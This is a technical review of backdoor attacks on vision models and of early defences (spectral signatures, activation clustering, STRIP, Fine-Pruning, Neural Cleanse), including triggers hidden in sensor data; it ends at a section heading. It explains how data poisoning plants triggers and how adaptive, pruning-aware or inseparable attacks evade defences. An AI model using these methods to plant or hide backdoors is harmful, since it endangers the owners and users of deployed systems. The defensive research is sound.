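# Backdoor defences in vision models and how they hold up when the trigger is hidden in sensor data

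## What a backdoor is, where a trigger can enter, and how defences are scored

A backdoor in a vision model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants before the model goes into use. The model performs as its owner expects on ordinary images, but when an image contains the trigger, a pattern, object or signal that the attacker chose in advance, it gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, it labels a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign, or a stranger in a particular pair of glasses as an employee with access to the building. The risk arises because many people take training images from public sources, rent training from a cloud service, or download a finished model and adapt it, and each of these gives an outsider some influence over what the model learns.

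The first backdoor attacks appeared in 2017 and the first defences a year later. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, collected 183 papers on defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that images were the most common test data. Vehicles and surveillance systems also depend on thermal cameras, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and event cameras (which report changes in brightness instead of whole frames). It is unclear whether defences developed on photographs work on data from these sensors. To answer this, we need to establish what counts as a backdoor, where the trigger enters and what the scores measure.

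### A patch and an overlay

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a fixed patch. They copied some of the training images, put the patch on the copies, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on everything together. Training a classifier means searching for weights θ that keep a total penalty small, and poisoning adds a second group of terms to that total:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),\, y_t\big)$$

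Here f is the network, x is an image, y is its correct label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, T puts the trigger on an image, and y_t is the attacker's target class. One set of weights can make both sums small, because a network usually has spare capacity and a patch that never changes is easy to learn.

Gu and colleagues tested a single bright pixel as the trigger on handwritten digits, using all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits. They then superimposed a Post-it-sized sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower on photographs of US traffic signs. With each sticker, the network classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified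 it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but they tested only one photograph.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, replaced the patch with a faint overlay, an attack that later papers call Blended. Every pixel of the altered image is a weighted average of the original image x and a pattern k, such as a cartoon or random noise:

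$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The blend ratio α sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attack worked better as α grew, so the pattern could be fainter in the training images than in the images later shown to the model. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Chen and colleagues worked with about 600,000 face images. For the overlay, 115 poisoned images, roughly 0.02% of the total, gave an ASR above 80%. With a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images gave an ASR above 90%.

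Both attacks are dirty-label, meaning that the attacker changes the labels of the altered images. A person checking the data by hand can catch this, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks like a mistake. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and relies on the network to associate the trigger with that class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, trace the method to 2019 work that used small perturbations or generative models to prepare such images. The size of the target class limits how much of the data the attacker can poison. In CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 100 equally sized classes, altering every image of the target class poisons only 1% of the data, as Abad and colleagues point out.

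### Adversarial examples and sensor spoofing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes adversarial examples from backdoor poisoning by what the attacker must control. Both attacks require access to the input at the time of use, but backdoor poisoning also requires access to the training data.

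Backdoors and adversarial examples are easy to confuse once cameras are involved. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) perturbed a raw image of a black swan so that the same classifier called it a plane after one camera's processing but not after another's. Nobody had tampered with the classifier's training, so a failure that appears with only one device does not prove there is a backdoor. The obvious control is to show the same trigger to a clean model. Gu and colleagues did this with the yellow square sticker, in a version of the attack meant to cause any wrong answer. The sticker lowered the clean model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored model's accuracy on signs with the sticker was 1.3%.

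Spoofing means feeding a sensor a deceptive physical signal. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes the LiDAR case, in which an attacker fires laser pulses that the sensor registers as reflections from objects that are not there. *MOBA* (2025) distinguishes spoofing, which happens when the model is in use and leaves it unaltered, from a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training. A third kind of attack puts malicious code inside the sensor, as Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) did with a LiDAR in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*. Like a backdoor, this code lies dormant until a signal arrives, but it corrupts the data before any model receives it, so a defence that examines the model's weights cannot detect it.

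### From the scene to the model's input

A vision model receives an array of numbers that is produced in several steps. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps for a vehicle's camera. Light from the scene passes through one or more lenses and a colour filter, then reaches a grid of light-sensitive elements. The usual filter repeats a block of four pixels, one red, one blue and two green, so each element measures only one colour.

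Each element builds up charge during the exposure. Readout circuits then convert the charge to digital values, often one row at a time, as *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes. The chip may also correct defective pixels or reduce noise. After that, an image signal processor fills in the two missing colours at every pixel (demosaicing), cuts the number of bits per pixel, adjusts colour, and often crops, scales and compresses the result.

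Anything that changes the data in a repeatable way at any of these points could in principle serve as a trigger:

- An object in the scene can carry it, as the sunglasses and the real Post-it did.
- Interference can add it inside the sensor. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) reports that the sensor has no means of separating charge that light produced from charge that electromagnetic interference induced.
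- The sensor's own defects and the processing software leave faint traces that differ from one camera to the next, and a backdoor can respond to those.
- An attacker with access to the file can write the trigger straight into the finished array. Gu and colleagues did this with their traffic-sign stickers.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes an unusual case where the trigger is outside the array. The trigger is the processor that runs the model, and it works through tiny differences in how devices round numbers.

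A trigger that starts in the scene has to survive optics, filtering, demosaicing and compression, while one that an experimenter writes directly into the image array skips all of these steps. Guo and Qian (2023), in *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, imitated the variation of real photography with flips, rotations and colour changes. The fixed patch's ASR on ResNet-18, a common network, fell only from 99.8% to 93.8%, but the ASR of WaNet, an attack that warps the image very slightly, fell from 99.9% to 15.0%. Although these were simulations and not photographs of triggers, they give a reason to doubt that results on image files carry over to cameras.

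The path differs for other sensors. A LiDAR produces a cloud of points, each with a position and the intensity of the returning light. NIST's taxonomy puts LiDAR, infrared and radar imaging under "image". That is reasonable for sorting attacks, but it doesn't show whether a defence designed for three colour channels can process a point cloud.

### What "hidden" can mean

In the everyday sense, a hidden trigger is one that people do not notice when they look at the image. Examples include a faint overlay and WaNet's warp, although Guo and Qian made the warp visible by subtracting the original image and magnifying the difference ten times.

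A trigger that people don't notice may still leave a strong trace in the numbers a defence examines. Those numbers come from the data themselves (input space), the model's internal activations (feature space) or its weights (parameter space). A trigger can be stealthy in one space but not another, so calling it "invisible" means little without specifying the space. Abad and colleagues list WaNet as stealthy in input space but not in feature space, and an attack called Adap-Blend as the reverse. A third attack, Grond, is stealthy in all three.

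A trigger in sensor data can also pass for the sensor's normal imperfection. Guo and Qian built one from the camera traces. They photographed ten kinds of object with ten phones and gave every training picture from one of the phones the target label, without changing any pixels. The ASR was between 90.7% and 99.9% on four network architectures. The attack required full control of the training, because ordinary training did not implant the backdoor reliably. Guo and Qian first trained a special network to pick up the traces, then transferred its behaviour to a standard one. The traces were detectable, since an early step of the attack used a classifier that recognised the phone, and anyone who checked the labels would have seen that they were false. Still, the experiment shows that a backdoor can work without altered pixels, so a defender who searches only for those may miss it.

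### Who controls what

How hard the defender's job is depends on who the attacker is.

| Attacker | Can change | Cannot change | What the defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoner | A small share of the training samples | The architecture and the training procedure | All the data, the training run and the finished weights |
| Training provider | Everything about the training | The architecture the customer specified and the customer's private test images | The finished weights |
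| Model supplier | The published weights | The user's later retraining | The weights and the user's own data |

Chen and colleagues assumed a weak attacker, the data poisoner, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Gu and colleagues assumed the stronger attackers. In their setup, a customer accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed figure. Those images are clean, so a backdoored model passes. They also tested what happens when a user retrains a downloaded model, and found that the backdoor survived but was much weaker. A backdoored network for US signs, retrained on Swedish ones, scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same retraining.

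Some defenders have less access than the table assumes. For example, the user of a commercial service may only be able to send queries and read answers. Some attackers, by contrast, know which defence is in place and design their attack against it. Researchers call them adaptive attackers.

Defences follow the same divisions. Before training, a defender can filter the data. During training, they can change the procedure to reduce the trigger's influence. After training, they can test the model for a backdoor, try to remove it by pruning or further training, or screen inputs while the model is in use. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed are applied after training, and about a third during it. Researchers commonly assume that the defender has a small set of clean samples. This is a mild assumption for colour photographs, but it may be a stronger one for radar or event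 data, where public collections are smaller.

### Reading the scores

In a dataset of ten equal classes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, a poisoning rate of 1% means the attacker has altered 500 training images. To measure the attack, the experimenter excludes the 1,000 test images that belong to the target class and puts the trigger on the other 9,000. If the model assigns 8,910 of those to the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) is 8,910 / 9,000, or 99%.

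Abbasi and colleagues define ASR over all triggered test images, including those from the target class, so even a model without a backdoor scores about 10% here because it classifies the target-class images correctly. Guo and Qian report 10.3% for WaNet on one network and rightly treat it as no backdoor. The same model would score close to zero under the stricter definition, which excludes target-class images. Comparing ASRs across papers without checking which definition each uses can therefore make a failed attack look slightly effective.

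Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and it should be compared with that of a model trained without a backdoor. Here, too, an average can hide a large drop in one class. When Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network was backdoored with a bomb-sticker trigger, its average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but its clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who tested each class separately might well have rejected the model.

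A low ASR does not by itself show that a defence works. A "repaired" network that answers "cat" to every image has an ASR of zero, provided the target was not cat, but its clean accuracy is only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. A low ASR also doesn't show that the network classifies triggered images correctly. A network that no longer labels a triggered stop sign as a speed limit may label it as a warning sign instead. Accuracy on triggered images, scored against their true labels, measures whether the defence has restored the right answers. Chen and colleagues also check the attack itself by measuring its success rate with a wrong trigger, which should be zero. If any pair of glasses produces the target label, the model is misclassifying people in glasses generally rather than responding to a specific trigger.

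Defences that detect backdoors rather than remove them need two more measures: the share of backdoored models or triggered inputs they catch, and the share of clean ones they flag by mistake. The false-alarm rate can determine whether anyone uses the defence. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a backdoor, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It raises about 60 alarms, of which 50 are false. An input filter that wrongly stops 1% of clean frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second interrupts a vehicle 18 times a minute. Most of the papers in Abad and colleagues' survey do not discuss what their defence does when there is no backdoor. This omission matters more when the sensor changes, because a threshold set on clean photographs may be wrong for clean thermal frames. Only tests on clean models and clean data from the new sensor can show whether it is.

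## Filtering poisoned training data and triggered inputs, 2018–2019

The earliest defences were filters. Two from 2018 search the training set for poisoned images, and one from 2019 screens the images given to a deployed model. All three rest on the assumption that an attacker can hide a trigger from people but not from the network. The network classifies a triggered stop sign differently from a clean one, so something inside it must differ between the two. A defender might find that difference in the network's internal activations, or in how much its prediction changes when the defender perturbs the image.

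The version about activations is called latent separability. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* as the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in some internal representation of the network. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that it held for a diverse set of earlier attacks, but also built attacks for which it fails.

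### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) considered a defender who trains the network on data from an outside source. After a dirty-label attack, the target class contains a large population of correctly labelled images and a small population of mislabelled images with the trigger.

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers. The list from a late layer is the image's feature vector, and images that the network treats alike have similar vectors. The filter works on these vectors as follows:

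1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Take all the images with one label, compute their feature vectors R(xᵢ), and subtract the class average R̂ from each.
3. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score every image by its squared projection onto that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

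5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned.
6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The method works if v points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the average feature vectors of the two populations. The covariance matrix of the whole class is then

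$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The first two terms are the variation within each population, and the last is the extra variation along the line joining their averages. When Δ is large, the last term dominates and v points nearly along that line.

Tran and colleagues proved that if the averages of the clean and poisoned populations differ by Δ, with ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, then some cut-off on the score puts less than a share ε of each population on the wrong side. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either population in any direction. The formula implies that a smaller group of poisoned images has to lie further from the clean ones. For the guarantee to hold, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about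 11σ apart if 5% is. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so a smaller gap may be enough on real data.

The same step fails on raw pixels because photographs of birds differ so much from one another that a small trigger does not show up in the main direction of variation. Training amplifies the trigger because it alone predicts the label. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned planes to the bird class, the largest singular value of the feature vectors rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the next largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

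The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, and the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class. In the main results, the filter removed every poisoned image in nine of sixteen settings. The hardest case was a grey pixel on planes labelled as birds. With 250 poisoned images, the ASR before filtering, measured on planes only, was 74.2%. The filter missed 57 of the 250, but retraining still reduced the ASR to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. Clean accuracy after retraining was between 92.2% and 93.0% in all sixteen settings, close to the clean-trained network's 92.7%.

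*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also describes the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean features do not separate well.

Tran and colleagues also tested the filter on a naturally varied class. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and repeated the attack with cars labelled as pets and with pets labelled as cars. At most six poisoned images survived the filter, and the attack success rate after retraining never exceeded 0.3%.

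The method is a little harder to use than it looks. The defender doesn't know the target class, so the method removes images from every class. With an assumed limit of 250 poisoned images, it discards 375 per class, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of these are clean. CIFAR-10 is large enough to absorb this loss, which might be too great for a small collection of radar images. Tran and colleagues also reported results for the layer where the filter removed the most poisoned images on average. A real defender can't choose a layer this way without knowing which images are poisoned, although filtering at many of the later layers did remove the backdoor.

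### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started from the same two populations but grouped them instead of ranking them. For each class, they reduced the activations of the last hidden layer to ten dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either is poison. The groups' sizes are one clue, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half (70/30 at worst), while poisoned classes split according to the share of poison. A more reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify that group's images. If it classifies most of the images labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, the group is probably poison. The defender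 can also look at the images, which in this case showed stop signs with a Post-it.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues grouped 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% when they grouped raw pixels. On US traffic signs, it grouped every image correctly when poisoned images made up 15% or 33% of the class. They could not test 10% or less on the signs because the model did not learn the backdoor at those levels. The method needs no trusted clean data, which was unusual at the time.

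### How much poison the filters tolerate

These experiments kept the poison to a minority of the target class. In the single-author preprint *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested what happens as that share grows, using a white 3×3 square to poison 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. All the poisoned images go into one class, so at 1%, 500 of them join 5,000 clean images and make up 9% of the class. At 5% they make up a third, and at 10% half.

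| Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | ASR | Spectral signatures (AUROC) | Poisoned images that clustering found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It declines as ε rises because the centre of the class moves towards the poisoned images. Measured along Δ, the average clean image lies ε‖Δ‖ from the centre and the average poisoned image lies (1−ε)‖Δ‖ from it. At ε = 5%, the squares of these distances are 0.0025 and 0.9025 times ‖Δ‖². At ε = 50%, both are 0.25 times ‖Δ‖², and the score does not separate the two groups however far apart they are. Clustering failed because Tamang had set it to flag a group only if it made up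 at most 35% of its class, a rule meant to prevent false alarms on clean classes.

Even with the rule, clustering wrongly flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the training images in two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data. In a parallel test on small chest X-rays, it flagged no clean images and found at least 99.5% of the poisoned ones at every poisoning rate. This is mildly encouraging because X-rays are a different kind of sensor data from colour photographs, but the trigger was again a square written directly into the image file.

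### STRIP

Neither training-set filter helps someone who buys a finished model, because a malicious seller will not hand over the poisoned data. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed a filter for this buyer, *STRIP*, which needs only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images.

A fixed trigger is useful to an attacker because it works on any image. Gao and colleagues used this property to detect triggers. If someone overlays a clean picture of an 8 with a picture of a 3, the network's answer depends on the mixture. If the 8 carries a trigger that remains visible in the mixture, the network still answers with the target class, whatever the other picture shows.

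STRIP blends each incoming image with N randomly chosen clean images, usually 100 in the experiments. For blend n, the model assigns a probability y to each of M classes. The filter computes the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how undecided the model is, and averages it over all the blends:

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

If a ten-class model assigns a probability of 0.99 to one class and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine, the entropy is about 0.11 bits, with about 0.014 from the first class and 0.098 from the others combined. If the model spreads its probability evenly over all ten classes, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. An image whose average entropy is close to 0.11 bits is suspicious.

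Gao and colleagues explain STRIP by saying that the predicted class of a clean image varies from blend to blend, but their formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend. If a model assigned every blend to a different class with complete confidence, the average entropy would be zero and STRIP would reject a clean image. The filter therefore depends on blending making the model unsure, and how unsure it becomes varies a great deal with the data.

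### Setting STRIP's threshold

The defender has no triggered images, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. The defender computes H for many clean images, fits a normal distribution to the results, and chooses a tolerable false-rejection rate (STRIP's term for the false-alarm rate). The threshold is the percentile of the fitted distribution that matches this rate. For one CIFAR-10 model, H had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false-rejection rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27. Gao and colleagues report 0.28, and the difference is probably rounding.

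The tests used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each setting. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes).

| Dataset and trigger | Mean entropy of clean images (bits) | Threshold at 1% false rejection (bits) | Triggered images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
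| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that a 1% false-rejection rate always kept false acceptances below 1%, but they report 1.85% for the nine-pixel square. The thresholds differ by a factor of 16 even among three sets of ordinary images. The normal distribution is only an approximation, and for the MNIST square it gave a negative threshold at a false-rejection rate of 0.05%. Entropy is never negative, so a filter with that threshold would accept every input.

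STRIP did well against several trigger variations on CIFAR-10. It caught every image with a full-image cartoon overlay at 70% transparency, and missed 0.1% when a small trigger was 90% transparent. Later results for faint, image-wide triggers are worse. *NCCR* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, gives STRIP a detection score of 0.99 for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, but 0.74 for the Blended overlay and 0.65 and 0.68 for two other triggers that spread over the image. Activation clustering scored above 0.98 on all four. Gao and colleagues used an eight-layer network and the later tests used a ResNet-34, which may explain part of the gap. STRIP's blending may also wash out a faint pattern.

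Gao and colleagues concluded that their own defence, STRIP, is not effective against triggers that work only on images from certain classes. They built a backdoor that responded to the trigger in seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The attack success rate was 98.2% in those classes and below 20% in the two other non-target classes. Triggered and clean images still had different entropy distributions, but a defender with only clean images would not know where to set the detection threshold. They also tried an adaptive attack that gave clean and triggered images similar entropies. It raised the entropy of clean images above 3 bits, close to the maximum for ten classes. A defender could notice this before using the model.

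With ten blends per image, the filter also added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6. It only rejects images, so a vehicle that discards a picture of a road sign still has to identify the sign. The alternative is to clean the image by shrinking it or reconstructing parts of it, but Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *REFINE* that stronger cleaning of this kind lowered clean accuracy as well as the ASR.

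### What each filter assumes

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every backdoor defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, because a trigger can be an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then pushed the model towards "cat". No general rule can determine whether a cat in a hat is poison or just an unusual cat. The three filters avoid this problem only when their own assumptions hold:

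- Spectral signatures require separable features: the poisoned images must differ from the clean ones in their class by more than the clean ones differ among themselves. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an attack for which the filter found no poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested. The poison must also be a minority of its class, and the defender must have a rough upper limit on its amount.
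- Activation clustering requires the same separation, in a form that k-means can find with two groups. The size test also requires clean classes to split fairly evenly, which the false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 data put in doubt.
- Both of these filters require access to the training set, with the poisoned samples still in it. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, gave their own versions of five defences, including all three filters, a backdoored model and clean images only. At full numerical precision, the overall detection rate was 20%. This is not a fair test of the two training-set filters, which had no poison to find.
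- STRIP requires a trigger that survives blending. It also requires blending to make sense for the data. Averaging two photographs is easy, but there is no equally obvious way to average two LiDAR point clouds, and researchers who later tried STRIP and spectral signatures on event-camera data had to deal with streams of events instead of pictures. Other input filters, such as SCALE-UP, disturb the image differently.
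- STRIP also requires a dominant fixed trigger, one pattern that overrides the rest of the image whatever the image shows. Abbasi and colleagues note that triggers which adapt to each input can get past filters of this type.
- STRIP requires clean images that resemble the ones the model will meet in use, both for blending and for setting the threshold.

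## Pruning neurons and reconstructing the trigger, 2018–2019

STRIP can stop a triggered image, but the backdoor stays in the model. To find out whether a model is safe, or to repair it, a buyer has to examine the model itself, usually with only the weights and some clean images. Three early defences took this approach. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images hardly use and retrains the rest. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that sends every image to a given class. ABS looks for a single neuron that can force a class. All three rely on the backdoor being compact, meaning that it depends on a small fixed trigger or a few dedicated neurons.

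### Removing neurons that clean images do not use

Gu and colleagues had noticed that triggered images activated neurons that stayed silent on clean ones. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this observation into a defence. They worked on the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel is a grid of responses to one learned feature, and they counted each channel as one neuron. The defender proceeds as follows:

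1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of every channel in the layer.
2. Remove the channel with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Keep removing channels in this order until clean accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it further on clean images from its existing weights.

Pruning first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered images, which has no effect. It then removes channels that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate drops. After that, it starts to remove channels necessary for classifying clean images. A defender without triggered images cannot see when the attack success rate drops, so they have to continue pruning until clean accuracy falls.

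Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested pruning on three backdoored networks. The triggers were sunglasses on faces, a noise pattern in recordings of spoken digits, and a Post-it on US traffic signs. Each attack failed abruptly once they had pruned between 68% and 82% of the channels. When they stopped pruning at a 4% loss of accuracy on clean inputs, the attack's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

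The traffic-sign attack had no target class and was meant to cause any wrong answer, so its figures are not attack success rates in the usual sense. Its success rate is 1 − A_trigger/A_clean, where A_trigger and A_clean are the accuracies on triggered and clean signs. Ordinary mistakes on triggered signs therefore count as successes for the attacker.

### Why fine-tuning follows pruning

Pruning alone failed against an adaptive attacker. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a pruning-aware attack in which clean and triggered inputs use the same small group of neurons. The defender prunes the unused neurons first, which leaves the backdoor intact. On the face network, the ASR did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. On the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack. Clean and triggered inputs can share neurons because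 the network can recognise a trigger from how strongly neurons respond, not only from which ones respond.

Fine-tuning alone has a different weakness. These networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, small changes to its weights do not affect the penalty, so training on clean images leaves those weights as the attacker set them. Fine-tuning should therefore miss a backdoor in these dormant neurons, though pruning can remove it. Fine-tuning can alter a backdoor in neurons that clean images also use. The table gives the attack's success rate after each defence. The traffic-sign rows use the special measure above.

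| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

These results only partly fit the explanation. On traffic signs, fine-tuning did little against the original attack and much more against the pruning-aware one, as expected. On speech, it did slightly worse against the pruning-aware attack, although clean inputs activated the neurons involved. On faces, it removed both backdoors without any pruning. Combining pruning with fine-tuning was at least as good as fine-tuning alone in every row and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Given a clean accuracy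 of 87.3%, the 28.8% attack success rate left on traffic signs means that the repaired network classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, up from less than 1%.

Ranking channels by their average activation is debatable. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) found that a backdoor shows more clearly in the peak of a channel's activation map than in measures that combine all its positions. Suppose one 4×4 map contains a single 8 and fifteen zeros, and another contains 0.5 everywhere. Both average 0.5, but the first map's peak is 16 times higher. A small patch could easily produce a map like the first because it occupies only a few positions. Cheng and colleagues pruned by peak instead, and report that this lowered the ASR while clean accuracy stayed high.

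Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg did not claim that their defence was guaranteed to work. The attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and might find weights close to a solution that fits the clean data and still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since with enough noise fine-tuning amounts to training from scratch, but did not settle how much noise a defender would need.

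### Searching for the smallest trigger

Fine-Pruning does not show a defender whether the model had a backdoor. A year later, Wang, Yao and colleagues aimed in *Neural Cleanse* to detect the backdoor first, then identify its target class and recover an approximate version of the trigger.

Their method is the original form of trigger inversion. In a clean model, it takes a large change to make every image look like a bird to the network. If the model has a backdoor that targets "bird", a change no bigger than the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore searches, for each class in turn, for the smallest change that sends images of the other classes there. The change has two parts, a mask m and a pattern Δ:

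$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and Δ holds the replacement colours. Where m is 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a suspected target class y_t, the search minimises

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f(x'),\, y_t\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images x. The first term penalises every image that the network does not assign to y_t. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values, so a solid 4×4 square has a norm of 16. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the pattern still worked on more than 99% of the clean images.

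### The anomaly index

The search always returns a mask for every class, including in a clean model. The defender then has to decide whether one mask is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse compares the norms with their median, using the median absolute deviation (MAD) as the measure of spread. If s_t is the mask norm for class t, then

$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j \,\lvert s_j - \operatorname{median}(s)\rvert, \qquad \text{index}_t = \frac{\lvert s_t - \operatorname{median}(s)\rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

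For normally distributed data, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the index is roughly the number of standard deviations between a class and the median. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a ten-class model gives mask norms of 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20. The median is 99.5. The sorted distances from the median are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 79.5, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 2.5. The last class has an anomaly index of 79.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 21, and the defender flags it. The outlier barely affects the MAD but would have inflated the standard deviation.

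If the last class had a norm of 96 instead of 20, as it might with a trigger covering the whole image, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the class's index would fall to 3.5 / 3.71, or about 0.9. The defender would miss the backdoor, even if the search had found a pattern that activates it, because the mask is no smaller than those of the clean classes. With these norms, the defender flags a class only if its mask norm is below about 92.

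A threshold of 2 also produces false alarms when there are many classes. If the norms of clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the median, or 29 in a model with 1,283 classes. In a backdoored face-recognition model of that size, Wang and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 23 classes along with the real target. None of their clean models had a class above the threshold, however, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide. They considered the false alarms harmless because repairing those classes reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%.

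### Reconstructed triggers and repairs

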